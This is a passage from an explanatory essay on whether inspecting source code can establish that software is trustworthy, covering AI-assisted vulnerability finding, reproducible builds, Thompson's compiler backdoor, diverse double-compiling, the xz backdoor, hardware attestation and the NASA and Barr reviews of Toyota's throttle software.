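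Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, had already given a theoretical reason to expect open and closed systems to be equally secure in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002). His argument starts from a pattern in the testing of large programs. If developers fix each bug as they find it, then after t hours of testing they find new bugs at a rate of roughly K/t, where K is a constant for that program. After ten times as much testing, the next bug takes about ten times as long to find. This happens if the program has about as many bugs that take 1,000 hours to find as bugs that take 10,000 or 100,000.

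Suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug λ times as hard to find, for attackers and defenders alike. In t hours, the defenders find only as many bugs as they would in t/λ hours with the source, so more bugs remain. An attacker with the source would find these at a rate of K/(t/λ), or λK/t. But the attacker doesn't have the source either and works λ times more slowly, which brings the rate back to K/t.

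For example, let K be 10 and let the defenders spend 10,000 hours. If the code is open, an attacker needs 1,000 hours on average to find a bug. If it is closed and λ is 5, the defenders' work is equivalent to only 2,000 hours, and an attacker with the source would need just 200 hours. Without the source, the attacker needs five times as long, which is again 1,000 hours.

Anderson did not think real products were this simple. The point of his model is that anyone who claims an advantage for open or closed code has to say which of its assumptions fails. The most obvious candidate favours closed code, because a company's own testers can read the source while attackers can't. The testers then work at full speed, while attackers still need five times as long, or 5,000 hours in the example.

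Openness has the advantage if it attracts extra defenders. If volunteers raise the defenders' total from 10,000 hours to 100,000, the attacker needs 10,000 hours, twice as long as in the best case for the closed program. The "many eyes" argument depends on this extra work, and Heartbleed shows that volunteers may not do it.

The model also assumes that defenders fix a bug as soon as they find it. The maker of a closed program may ignore a report for months, while anyone can write a fix for an open one. But open source developers often prepare their fixes in public, so an attacker can work out the fault from the fix before users have installed the new version. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn such public clues into working attacks, which leaves projects less time to release their fixes.

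Defenders may not be able to protect a program with many obscure faults, even if they spend far more time searching than an attacker does. Suppose the program has a million faults, and each would take one person a billion hours to find on average. An attacker who spends 1,000 hours can expect to find one. Defenders who spend 10 million hours will find about 10,000, or 1 percent of them, so there is a 99 percent chance that they have missed the one the attacker found.

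### Readers that don't get bored

Language models have recently become much better at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that on CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, they found under 20 percent at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities in open source libraries, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026).

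Two months later the company announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. At first it gave access only to selected companies and open source developers, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar models.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how they used the model to look for vulnerabilities. They put a program and its source code on a computer with no internet connection. The model first scored each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet would get a 5. The team then started many copies of the model, each with a short prompt to find a vulnerability and a different file to concentrate on, beginning with the highest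 scores. Each copy read the code, ran the program to test for possible bugs, and either reported a bug with a demonstration or reported that there was none. Another copy then checked whether each reported bug was real and important.

This deals with several weaknesses of human volunteers. Every copy is looking for security faults, which made a large difference in the experiment by Braz and colleagues. The copies also divide up the files, whereas volunteers may each assume that somebody else has read the dull ones.

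The oldest fault the team found was in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It was 27 years old and let a stranger crash a machine over the network. When some data goes missing between two computers, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD's code checked that the end of each reported stretch was plausible, but not the start. That omission was normally harmless. Elsewhere, though, the code would fail if the start was both below one value and above a larger one. This is impossible in ordinary arithmetic, but OpenBSD compared the numbers by subtracting them, and the result could wrap round, as it does in `sumstore`. An unchecked start could therefore be so far out of range that both comparisons came out true.

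A person reading this code could have noticed the missing check and correctly concluded that it did no harm on its own. They could also have seen the second problem and dismissed it because the condition that triggers it seemed impossible. To find the vulnerability, they had to consider both problems together and remember how the computer does subtraction.

The second example comes from FFmpeg, a library that many video services use. A frame of video can consist of several regions, and FFmpeg kept a table of which region each block of pixels belonged to, using 65,535 to mean "no region". But FFmpeg didn't limit the number of regions in a frame, so a real region could also be numbered 65,535. The program could then treat an empty space as part of the picture and write data where it shouldn't.

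The mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Ordinary videos use only a few regions per frame, so nobody encountered it. Researchers had also fuzzed FFmpeg, testing it with millions of randomly generated files, and never triggered it. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the vulnerability critical, because they think an attacker would struggle to exploit it.

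The search was cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced the 27-year-old fault and several dozen other findings. The run that found the fault cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000. By comparison, a reviewer paid $100 an hour could read 40,000 lines once for $20,000, and the Linux kernel is a thousand times longer than that.

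The blog Open Source Security concluded in April 2026 that nobody had really been looking at open source code, since people with language models were now finding vulnerabilities everywhere they looked. "Nobody" is an exaggeration, since people had already found many faults. But the blog also suggested that much open source code was good because programmers feared others would read it, as Hoepman and Jacobs had expected.

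These successes are weaker evidence that readers would find deliberate cheating. Most of the faults that Carlini and colleagues describe involve a program misusing its memory. The team chose this kind partly because a tool can confirm it automatically, which makes false alarms easy to remove. Volkswagen's software did what its programmers intended without misusing memory or crashing, and no tool can automatically confirm a violation of emissions law in the same way. Mythos Preview has also found faults in programs' logic, including one in the encryption library wolfSSL that would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. But the purpose of that code was clear, and its programmers wanted it to work.

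### Finding faults faster than people can fix them

By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open source projects, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The total has since grown, and it now includes findings by other Claude models. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
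| Possible vulnerabilities that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
| Findings that the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Findings that Anthropic reported to projects | 5,087 |
| Findings that projects acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Findings that projects repaired | 629 |

Of the reported findings, 3,225 went to the projects without an outside check. Projects had fixed about 12 percent of the findings they received, and less than 2 percent of everything the models had produced.

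Open source projects have too few people to handle the reports they receive. A project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the official version, have to judge each report, then write, test and release a repair. Daniel Stenberg and six other volunteers maintain curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on a vast number of devices. They received 181 reports in 2025, about as many as in the previous two years combined, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Finding More Bugs Than Open-Source Teams Can Fight Off* (2026). Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

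Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, thinks the project has fallen far short of its publicity. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. The ledger had gained just 15 fixes since early September, while the models had produced nearly 12,000 more findings. Anthropic reports 629 fixes and warns that it may not hear about every repair, but even that figure is far below the number of findings.

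Garrity also doubts the quality of the findings. The outside firms confirmed 94 percent of those they checked, but Anthropic's count of confirmed findings includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Stenberg's experience was much worse. He assessed 34 of the 45 reports that curl had received and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

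Yet professional testers rejected only one of 97 serious findings from an early version of the scanning service that Anthropic now offers to maintainers. They judged 85 worth reporting and 11 to be genuine duplicates, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*. The two samples are small and come from different projects, so they may differ in quality. But Anthropic also admits that its reports can get a project's security assumptions wrong. If curl's maintainers warn users in the documentation never to feed it a certain kind of input, a tester may consider a crash on that input a vulnerability when Stenberg does not, because they are checking the program against different specifications.

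A project with enough staff can fix faults quickly. Mozilla, which makes the open source browser Firefox, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version while testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Companies using another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. Anthropic says this was mainly because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

Other groups now try to spare the maintainers some of the work. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. The security firm Trail of Bits sends proposed repairs along with many of its reports. Its running count is 2,036 possible bugs in 70 programs, and the projects have accepted repairs for 466 (23 percent).

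AI can also write the repairs. Google's CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open source projects between April and October 2025, according to *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026). But a maintainer still has to decide whether to trust each fix, and a program built from many open source components may need a new release of every component in turn.

Until a project repairs a fault, the discovery helps only those who know about it, and others may find it too. In September, VulnCheck identified 18 faults that projects had repaired before Anthropic reported them. In those cases the other finder evidently meant no harm. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but concede that attackers could benefit first. Anthropic restricts access to its strongest models partly for this reason. A group writing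 for the Association for Computing Machinery, whose work Zorz summarises, doubts that such restrictions will help much, because general-purpose models keep getting stronger.

### Closed programs are easier to read now

Carlini and colleagues also used Mythos Preview on closed software, following the software makers' rules for outside researchers. They report that it could find ways to attack a program by working backwards from the binary. People could already work backwards from a binary, as Contag and colleagues did with Volkswagen's engine computer, but it took rare skills and a lot of patience. In Anderson's terms, AI lowers λ, the factor by which hiding the source slows a reader down. If λ falls from 5 to 1.5, a company whose testers have the source gains much less by keeping it from attackers.

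The change also weakens the claim that openness is necessary. If an outsider can find most faults in a binary, the public can check a product whose maker refuses to publish the code. But the outsider lacks the names and comments that the programmers wrote in the source code, may need the maker's permission to take the software apart, and usually can't fix the faults they find.

Makers of closed software can use the same AI models to check their own source code without publishing it. Within about a month, Anthropic and roughly 50 Glasswing partners, including Cisco, found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. The advantage of publishing is that the maker no longer decides who checks the program, which model they use, or whether anyone hears about the results.

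### What does a clean review prove?

If a program has a 50 percent chance of containing one serious fault, and a reviewer would notice such a fault a quarter of the time, then a review that finds nothing wrong lowers the chance that the fault is there to 43 percent. Ten such reviews by independent reviewers of the same ability lower it to about 5 percent.

Additional reviews give less assurance if all the readers share a blind spot, as Volkswagen's owners did. If there is a 30 percent chance that none of the reviewers could recognise a fault of this sort, no number of clean reviews can bring the probability that it is present below 23 percent. Most of the people who read OpenBSD's code presumably could not have recognised its 27-year-old fault.

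The overlap between two reviewers' lists of faults gives a rough estimate of how many faults are left. Ecologists use the same method, known as capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later see what share of a new catch has marks. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faults in a program and another finds 15, with 5 in common. The second reviewer found 5 of the first one's 20, or a quarter. If the second reviewer also found a quarter of all the faults, then the total is about 4 × 15 = 60. Together the two found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different faults, so about 30 remain.

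Some faults are harder to find than others, but this estimate assumes that all are equally easy. Suppose the program contains 216 faults. Sixteen are easy, and the first reviewer has a 62 percent chance of finding each of them. The other 200 are hard, and the chance is only 5 percent. The second reviewer is three-quarters as likely to find any given fault. On average, the first will find about 20, the second about 15, and they will have about 5 in common, as before. The method still gives an estimate of 60 faults, which would leave 30 unfound, but 186 remain.

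In general, if p is the first reviewer's chance of finding a particular fault and q is the second's, the method gives roughly

N × (average of p) × (average of q) ÷ (average of p × q)

where N is the true number of faults. When the faults that are hard for one reviewer are also hard for the other, the average of p × q is larger than the product of the two averages, so the estimate is too low. Faults that neither reviewer could ever find don't affect the counts at all, whether there are ten of them or ten thousand. The estimate can also be too high, if the reviewers have different specialities or read different files and so overlap less than chance would suggest.

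The same problem arises with AI. By November, Garrity had counted more than 1,600 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, but they are weak evidence that the faults are running out. Most are cases in which Anthropic's models found the same bug twice, and copies of one model, or closely related models, are likely to miss the same things.

Firefox shows that many vulnerabilities can remain in a program after a capable reader has searched it. Its developers used Claude Opus 4.6 to search version 148 and fixed what they found. Two versions later, using Mythos Preview, they found more than ten times as many vulnerabilities as in the first search.

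## Is the code that was read the code that runs?

Even someone who reads source code perfectly can vouch only for that code, not the binary that users run. Several people and programs handle the software before it reaches users.

Suppose the maker of the infusion pump publishes all its code and a thousand experts find nothing wrong. A compiler then translates the code, usually on a company's build server. A packager bundles the result with libraries and installation scripts, an update channel delivers the package to the hospital, and the pump's start-up software loads it. At any of these steps, someone could substitute code that the experts never saw.

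Attackers have added malicious code to programs while they were being built. According to the web page David A. Wheeler maintains for his *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), a counterfeit copy of Xcode, the software developers use to build iPhone apps, added malicious code to more than 4,000 apps in 2015, including WeChat. The developers could not have found it by reading their own source code. In the SolarWinds break-in, discovered in 2020, intruders put malware on the company's build server, and it added a backdoor to the product during compilation.

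The update channel is often poorly protected too. *Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026) tested 25 package managers, the tools that programmers use to download other people's code. Ryan routed their traffic through a server that added malware to genuine packages, and checked whether the malware ran. A package manager can prevent this by comparing a hash of each download with a hash it already trusts. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one bit of the file changes the string. Only two of the 25 checked every package. Another nine did so if the project included a file of expected hashes, and five needed both such a file and extra steps. The remaining nine failed even with such a file or had no equivalent.

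Sometimes the device prevents the comparison. The messaging service Telegram publishes instructions for rebuilding its app from source. But Apple encrypts the apps it distributes, so an iPhone owner can't extract the installed binary to compare it without first breaking the phone's protections. British experts with private access to Huawei's source code also struggled to match it to the binaries in its equipment.

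### A backdoor that is in no source code

A hospital could try to avoid all these parties by compiling the pump's code itself. Ken Thompson (1984), one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why that might not be enough. He made the argument in three stages.

He began with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can also contain any amount of extra material and print that too.

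Programmers write the C compiler in C, so they need an existing compiler to compile each new one. Suppose they want the compiler to support `\v`, which stands for the vertical tab character. They first write in the compiler's source code that `\v` means 11, the character's number. Once they have compiled this, they can change the source code to say that `\v` means `\v`, because the new compiler already translates `\v` to 11. The number 11 no longer appears in the source code, but every later compiler inherits the number from the binary that compiled it.

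Finally, Thompson used the same trick for a backdoor. He changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password that only he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this change, so he added a second one, which detected when the compiler was compiling a new version of itself and inserted both changes into it. He compiled this version once and then deleted both changes from the source code. From then on, the compiler's clean source code produced a corrupted compiler, which added the backdoor when it compiled the login program's clean source code.

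A binary's behaviour therefore depends on the compiler as well as the source code. The same source code can produce a normal login program or one with a backdoor, so nobody can tell which they have by reading it. Reading the compiler's source code isn't enough either, because a clean compiler and a corrupted one can have identical source code. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

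This proves that source code isn't enough, but such a backdoor might still be detected. The extra instructions are in the binary, where a patient expert might find them. The compiler also has to recognise its own source code, so a big enough rewrite could stop the backdoor from spreading. Thompson tried out his corrupted compiler, and Wheeler recounts that a bug made it grow by one byte every time someone recompiled it. Its users noticed and experimented until they broke the mechanism, though Thompson isn't sure they ever understood what it was.

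The attack can also use an ordinary build tool instead of a compiler. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used this method to put a backdoor in almost every binary in a complete Linux installer, without changing any source code.

### Building it again and comparing

The most widely used defence is the reproducible build, a build process that yields the same binary, bit for bit, whenever anyone repeats it. If several people independently compile the published source code and all get the same file that users download, an intruder on the original build server can't have changed that file.

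Most builds aren't reproducible by default. Levsen (2026) explains in *reproduce.debian.net* that the usual causes are timestamps and the names of folders on the builder's computer, which end up in the binary. Levsen works on reproducibility for Debian, a volunteer project that packages Linux together with tens of thousands of other programs. When Debian's build server compiles a package, it also records the build environment in a file. A separate rebuilding service recreates that environment, compiles the source code again and compares the result with the package that Debian distributes.

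In May 2026 Levsen gave these results for packages compiled for ordinary PCs:

| Collection | Reproduced | Source packages that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Next release ("forky") | 97.2% | 512 |
| Current release ("trixie") | 95.6% | 803 |
| Security updates to the current release | 82.7% | 15 |

The last row covers few packages, but they are the ones users are told to install immediately. That month, Debian's release team began to block new packages that can't be reproduced and existing ones that stop being reproducible (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). Gevers later added that maintainers could ask for exceptions. Older packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now.

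On one computer that Levsen used as an example, about 97 percent of the installed packages were reproducible, but 60 of the 2,268 were not. Most such failures are probably harmless, but an attacker needs only one package, and a backdoor is easier to hide when everybody expects some builds to differ.

Other collections vary widely. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, rebuilt 709,816 packages from the Nix collection and reproduced between 69 and 91 percent, depending on the year. Results are much worse for the Python packages that much AI software depends on. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates this work, summarises a study of 12,180 popular Python releases by Dietrich and colleagues. Two automatic rebuilding tools produced identical files in only 15.4 and 19.1 percent of their rebuilds.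 The team showed that many of the other rebuilds were equivalent to the originals despite the differences, but relying on that result means trusting another program to decide which differences matter.

Reproducibility can also be lost over time. In *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that had once been reproducible. They succeeded with 83.7 percent, and 94 percent of those still matched the originals. So about a fifth of the versions were no longer reproducible, mostly because something needed for the build had disappeared from the internet.

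Somebody independent also has to rebuild the software. Levsen runs Debian's main rebuilding service, but he invited his audience to set up their own, asking, "do you really want to put all your trust in me?" Researchers are working on an alternative in which the builder supplies a cryptographic proof that a particular compiler turned particular source code into the binary. Reproducible Builds describes a version by Ron and Monperrus that would spare users from recreating the build.

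Neither method rules out the compiler attack Thompson described. If all the rebuilders use the same corrupted compiler, they will all get the same corrupted binary, and comparing their results will show no difference.

### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler developed a test for this case from an idea by the programmer Henry Spencer. Let A be the compiler binary that we want to check, and let s be its published source code. We also need a second compiler, T, that can compile s. In the simplest case, where A is supposed to be the result of compiling s with an earlier copy of itself, the test has three steps:

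1. Compile s with T, and call the result X.
2. Compile s again, this time with X, and call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

X will look nothing like A, because T translates source code into instructions differently. But if T compiles s faithfully, X behaves as s prescribes. If A does too, then X and A are two versions of the same compiler and must give the same output for the same input. Compiling s with A gives A, so Y, the result of compiling s with X, must be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's changes, however, X doesn't contain them and won't add them to Y, so Y and A will differ.

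Compiling s with A and checking that the result is A wouldn't be enough. Thompson's compiler would pass that test because it reproduces itself.

Wheeler calls the method diverse double-compiling and formally proves that, given certain assumptions, if Y and A match, then A corresponds to s. He also proves that uncorrupted compilers always match under normal conditions. A mismatch therefore means that some assumption is false, possibly for an innocent reason, such as the maker keeping poor records of how it built A. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the large and widely used GCC and a small one that he had deliberately corrupted.

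The main assumption is that T contains nothing that would affect the result when it compiles s. Wheeler points out that this is weaker than assuming T is trustworthy in general. T can be slow, full of bugs that don't affect the result, or contain a backdoor aimed at some other program. The computer that runs the test and the tool that compares the files must also be free of tampering that would affect the outcome.

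A reader of LWN's *Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC) counters "trusting trust"* (2013) objected that this concedes Thompson's point, because users must still either build everything themselves or trust whoever supplied compiler T. Wheeler replies that an attacker now has to corrupt both compilers, and that the defender can choose T after the attack has happened, write it personally, or repeat the test with several different compilers. This is a large improvement in practice, but the objection is right that DDC doesn't provide certainty, because its proof depends on an assumption about T.

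The method is more useful when the compilers are very different. Developers used it on GNU Mes, a small C compiler, by rebuilding it on three Linux distributions with three versions of GCC, and they got identical binaries. Wheeler welcomed the result but considered it limited evidence, because a backdoor that all three versions of GCC had inherited might have survived.

After a successful test, people can go back to reading source code instead of binaries, but the test doesn't show whether the source code is any good.

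### Starting from 357 bytes

Thompson's backdoor survives because every compiler is built with an older binary. Another way to defeat it is to build a compiler up from a program small enough for a person to check every byte.

*The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes how the makers of Guix, a Linux distribution, did so. They begin with hex0, a 357-byte program that reads pairs of characters such as 58, turns each pair into the byte with that value, and ignores comments. To write `sumstore` for hex0, a programmer would type the fourteen characters of its machine code, 48 01 fe 48 89 32 c3. The source code of hex0 is also a list of such pairs, with comments explaining them. Because a reader can match this list to the binary by hand, they count the binary as source code.

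The developers use hex0 to build a slightly more convenient tool, use that to build another, and so on until they have a simple C compiler. They use this compiler to build GNU Mes, then work up to an old version of GCC, a newer one, and eventually more than 22,000 packages. At each step someone can read the source code of the next tool, and no step requires a pre-existing compiler binary.

The Guix project describes Thompson's attack as only a symptom of failing to build everything from source in this way. That is fair for compilers, but the process still depends on two large binaries. One is the program that directs the first builds, which is about 25 megabytes, roughly 73,000 times the size of hex0. The other is an existing Linux kernel, on which the whole process runs. Huberdeau (2026), in *A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell*, starts instead with a C compiler that can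 run in any standard shell (the program that interprets typed commands). Many people have written shells independently, so a user can repeat the process with several and compare the results.

All software runs on a processor, and Thompson warned that a backdoor in the processor's internal code would be almost impossible to detect. Wheeler thinks his method could in principle extend to hardware, but notes that checking whether two chips are identical is much harder than checking whether two files are.

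### The xz backdoor

In 2024 an attacker used a simpler method to make the code people ran differ from the code they read. The target was XZ Utils, a set of open source data compression tools that most Linux systems include. For years it had one main maintainer, Lasse Collin, who worked on it unpaid. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes in late 2021, while other accounts complained that the project was moving too slowly and needed another maintainer. Tan eventually gained the right to publish releases.

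Open source projects usually keep their code in a public repository that records every change, but many Linux distributions build their packages from a release archive, a file that a maintainer prepares separately. Tan put the main part of a backdoor in the repository, disguised as damaged files for testing the compression software. The build script that activated it appeared only in the release archive, so anyone who read the repository would have seen unreadable test data but nothing that used it maliciously. On certain systems, the backdoor let whoever held a secret key run commands through SSH, the standard program for logging in remotely.

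Tan published the first backdoored version on 24 February 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was measuring its performance on a test version of Debian when he noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, compared the archive with the repository, and announced the backdoor on 29 March. By then it had reached test versions of several distributions, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

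Reproducible builds would not have stopped this attack. Distributions used the release archive as their source code for XZ Utils, so anyone who rebuilt the package from it would have got the same backdoored binary. The missing check was a comparison of the archive with the repository. That comparison is difficult because archives often contain automatically generated files that the repository doesn't. Reproducible Builds describes a tool by Li and colleagues that matches released Python packages to the exact repository version they came from. In a test on 2,984 packages, the conventional method of relying on version labels failed for 15 percent, which left reviewers with more than 10 million changes to examine. The new tool reduced this to under 65,000.

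Nobody found the xz backdoor by reading the code, although the archive was public for five weeks and packagers at several distributions handled it. Freund found it by measuring a running program, just as the researchers in West Virginia measured the exhaust of Volkswagen's cars. A user of closed software could also notice slow logins like the ones that alerted him.

Openness mattered much more to what happened next. Freund could trace the delay from SSH into a library that somebody else maintained, read its build scripts, and compare the archive with the project's history, all without asking permission. With a closed product, he might have just reported the half-second delay to the vendor. After he published his findings, strangers analyzed the backdoor within days, and distributions quickly withdrew the affected versions. The public record also let people reconstruct how Tan had won the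 maintainer's trust.

But the project's openness also let an anonymous stranger become a maintainer. A company would have known whom it was employing, although the SolarWinds intruders didn't need to be employees. The discovery also depended on the attacker's carelessness, since Freund would have had no reason to investigate if the backdoor had been faster. A bug also drew attention to Thompson's compiler. We hear about the backdoors whose authors made mistakes, so we can't infer from these cases how many better ones are still in use.

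### When the program runs on somebody else's computer

All these checks require a copy of the binary. Someone who uses a search engine or a chatbot doesn't have one. Even if the company publishes its source code and a reproducible binary, it can run something else on its servers.

A public log of binaries is part of the answer. The company adds each version's hash to a list from which it can't quietly remove anything. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash is left. If anyone alters an old entry, that final hash changes. The company can prove that an entry is in a log of a million entries by supplying only about 20 hashes, from which the user's device can recompute the final one. The programming language Go uses such a log for its packages and was the only system in Ryan's tests to verify signatures by default.

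A public log makes it risky to give one person a special version with a backdoor, because that version has to appear in the log. Outsiders still have to examine the entries. They also have to check with each other that they see the same final hash, or the company could show different logs to different people.

The log doesn't show which version a server is running. Companies check this with hardware attestation, in which a protected part of the server's processor hashes the software as it loads and signs the result with a secret key. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone and combines attestation with a public log. Apple publishes the binaries its servers run and records their hashes in the log. Before an iPhone sends a request, it checks the server's signed hash against the log, then encrypts the request so that only servers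 that have passed the check can read it.

This protects users against a rogue employee who installs different software in the data centre, and makes it harder for Apple to change the software secretly. But Apple designs the processors, certifies their keys and writes the iPhone software that performs the check, so users have little protection against Apple itself forging the evidence. Users also rely on outside researchers to find problems in the published software. Apple gives them tools to run it on a Mac and pays for reports of serious vulnerabilities, but it has published source code for only some components, so researchers must do much of the work from binaries.

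The keys in the hardware must also stay secret. In 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from Intel server processors that they had physical access to. Someone with such a key can sign a false statement about what a server is running. Apple uses different processors, but its users depend on the same kind of key staying secret. Zingg and colleagues write that using such hardware to certify how a developer trained a language model "only shifts the trust" to whoever vouches for the hardware.

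## What have experts with full access to source code been able to conclude?

A fault may survive in public code for years because nobody competent examined it. Cases in which skilled people were paid to examine the code show more clearly what inspection can achieve. NASA studied Toyota's engine control software, a British centre spent a decade studying Huawei's telecoms equipment, and official reviewers examined a Swiss internet voting system before outsiders saw its code.

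### NASA and the Toyota throttle

In 2010, NHTSA, the US car safety regulator, asked NASA engineers to find out whether electronics could explain the Toyotas' sudden acceleration. In older cars, a cable connects the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. In the cars NASA studied, sensors measure the pedal's position and a computer controls how far the throttle opens, so a software fault could in principle open it when nobody is pressing the pedal.

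The investigators had unrestricted access to the design and the source code, according to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011). They concentrated on the 2005 four-cylinder Camry, which had a consistently high rate of complaints. According to the report's software appendix, the team read the code from mid-April to mid-August 2010 in two offices that Toyota controlled, on computers that Toyota supplied, and agreed not to take any code away. Toyota's engineers met the team several times a day, with an interpreter, and the company flew in specialists to answer questions.

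The team ran several static analysers, programs that search source code for suspicious patterns without running it, and found "remarkably little overlap" between their warnings. Little overlap suggests that many faults remain, as it does with human reviewers, although these analysers were partly looking for different kinds of mistake.

NASA also used a model checker called Spin, which checks every possible sequence of events in a simplified model of the program, whereas an ordinary test tries only one. The team modelled the parts of the software that seemed most likely to cause sudden acceleration, such as those that read the pedal and drive the throttle motor. Spin found some potential problems, but they all required unrealistic delays, and NASA could not connect any of them to acceleration. The engineers also simulated the throttle control system and tested real cars.

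NASA examined more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code and found no software defect that would make a car accelerate by itself. It limited this finding to "the tools utilized during the course of this study". It also wrote that no reasonable amount of analysis or testing could prove a modern car's electronics and software free of errors, and that the lack of proof against Toyota's system "does not vindicate" it.

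Toyota's own road tests could not settle the matter either. The company reported 35 million miles of testing between 2005 and 2010, but drivers reported unintended acceleration only about once every 1.4 billion miles. If software had caused every one of those incidents, the chance of one occurring during the tests would have been 2.5 percent (1 − e^(−35/1,400)). Even if the true rate was ten times the reported one, the tests would probably not have produced an incident.

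NASA's engineers made one of their discoveries by taking apart a faulty pedal, not by reading code. The pedal came from a car whose owner had complained, and a hair-thin crystal of tin had grown between two of its electrical contacts. In some conditions, the short circuit made the car lurch when the driver pressed the pedal slowly. Releasing the pedal still closed the throttle, and NASA found no sign in the warranty records that such short circuits were a common cause of the complaints.

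In February 2011 the US Transportation Secretary, Ray LaHood, said, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas," in a press release that the U.S. Department of Transportation (2019) keeps online. In the same release, NASA's Michael Kirsch said only that the team had found no evidence of such a cause. LaHood's claim went further than that finding, because failing to find a cause does not prove that none exists. Michigan Public (2011) reported that NASA had found driver error instead. NASA accepted that some drivers press the wrong pedal, but wrote that nobody could estimate from the available data how often this happens.

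### The same code, read for longer

In September 2007 a 2005 Camry crashed in Oklahoma, injuring its driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger. For the 2013 trial, the plaintiffs hired Michael Barr, an expert in the software inside devices such as cars and pacemakers. In his slides for the jury, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr reported defects that could cause unintended acceleration.

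| | NASA | Barr's team |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Offices that Toyota controlled | A secure room in Maryland |
| Time with the code | About 4 months | About 18 months |
| Cars | Mainly the 2005 four-cylinder Camry | Several models from about 2002 to 2010 |
| Code of the chip that monitors the main processor | Not supplied | Reviewed for some models |
| Methods | Static analysis, model checking, simulation, tests on cars | Closer reading that built on NASA's work, tests on cars |
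| Conclusion | No software cause found, but the system not vindicated | Software more likely than not caused the crash |

The Camry's engine computer runs 24 small programs, called tasks, side by side. One of them, which Barr called Task X, calculates how far the throttle should open and writes the result in memory. Another task reads the result and drives the throttle motor. Barr's explanation of the crash starts with a memory error:

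1. A software bug or a hardware fault changes one bit in the table where the operating system records which tasks are running.
2. Task X stops. The other task holds the throttle at the last value that Task X wrote.
3. The main safety checks stop as well, because they are part of Task X.
4. A watchdog, a timer that should restart the computer when its software fails, doesn't detect that Task X has stopped.
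5. The separate monitor chip reacts only when the driver presses or releases the brake. A driver who is already braking has to lift their foot off the pedal completely.

Engineers tested parts of this sequence by stopping Task X in real cars. In one test, the car accelerated for 30 seconds and passed 90 miles an hour without any safety check intervening.

Some of Barr's findings contradict NASA's understanding of the car. NASA believed that the main processor's memory could correct single-bit errors. According to Barr, Toyota had told NASA this, but the 2005 Camry had no such protection. Toyota had also told NASA that the stack, an area of memory for temporary data, was at most 41 percent full. Barr calculated that the maximum was at least 94 percent, partly because Toyota had left about 350 functions out of its analysis. A stack that overflows can overwrite the data next to it, which is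 one way the memory error in step 1 can happen.

The source code doesn't show whether a memory chip corrects its own errors, so NASA relied on the company it was investigating for that information, which affected its conclusion.

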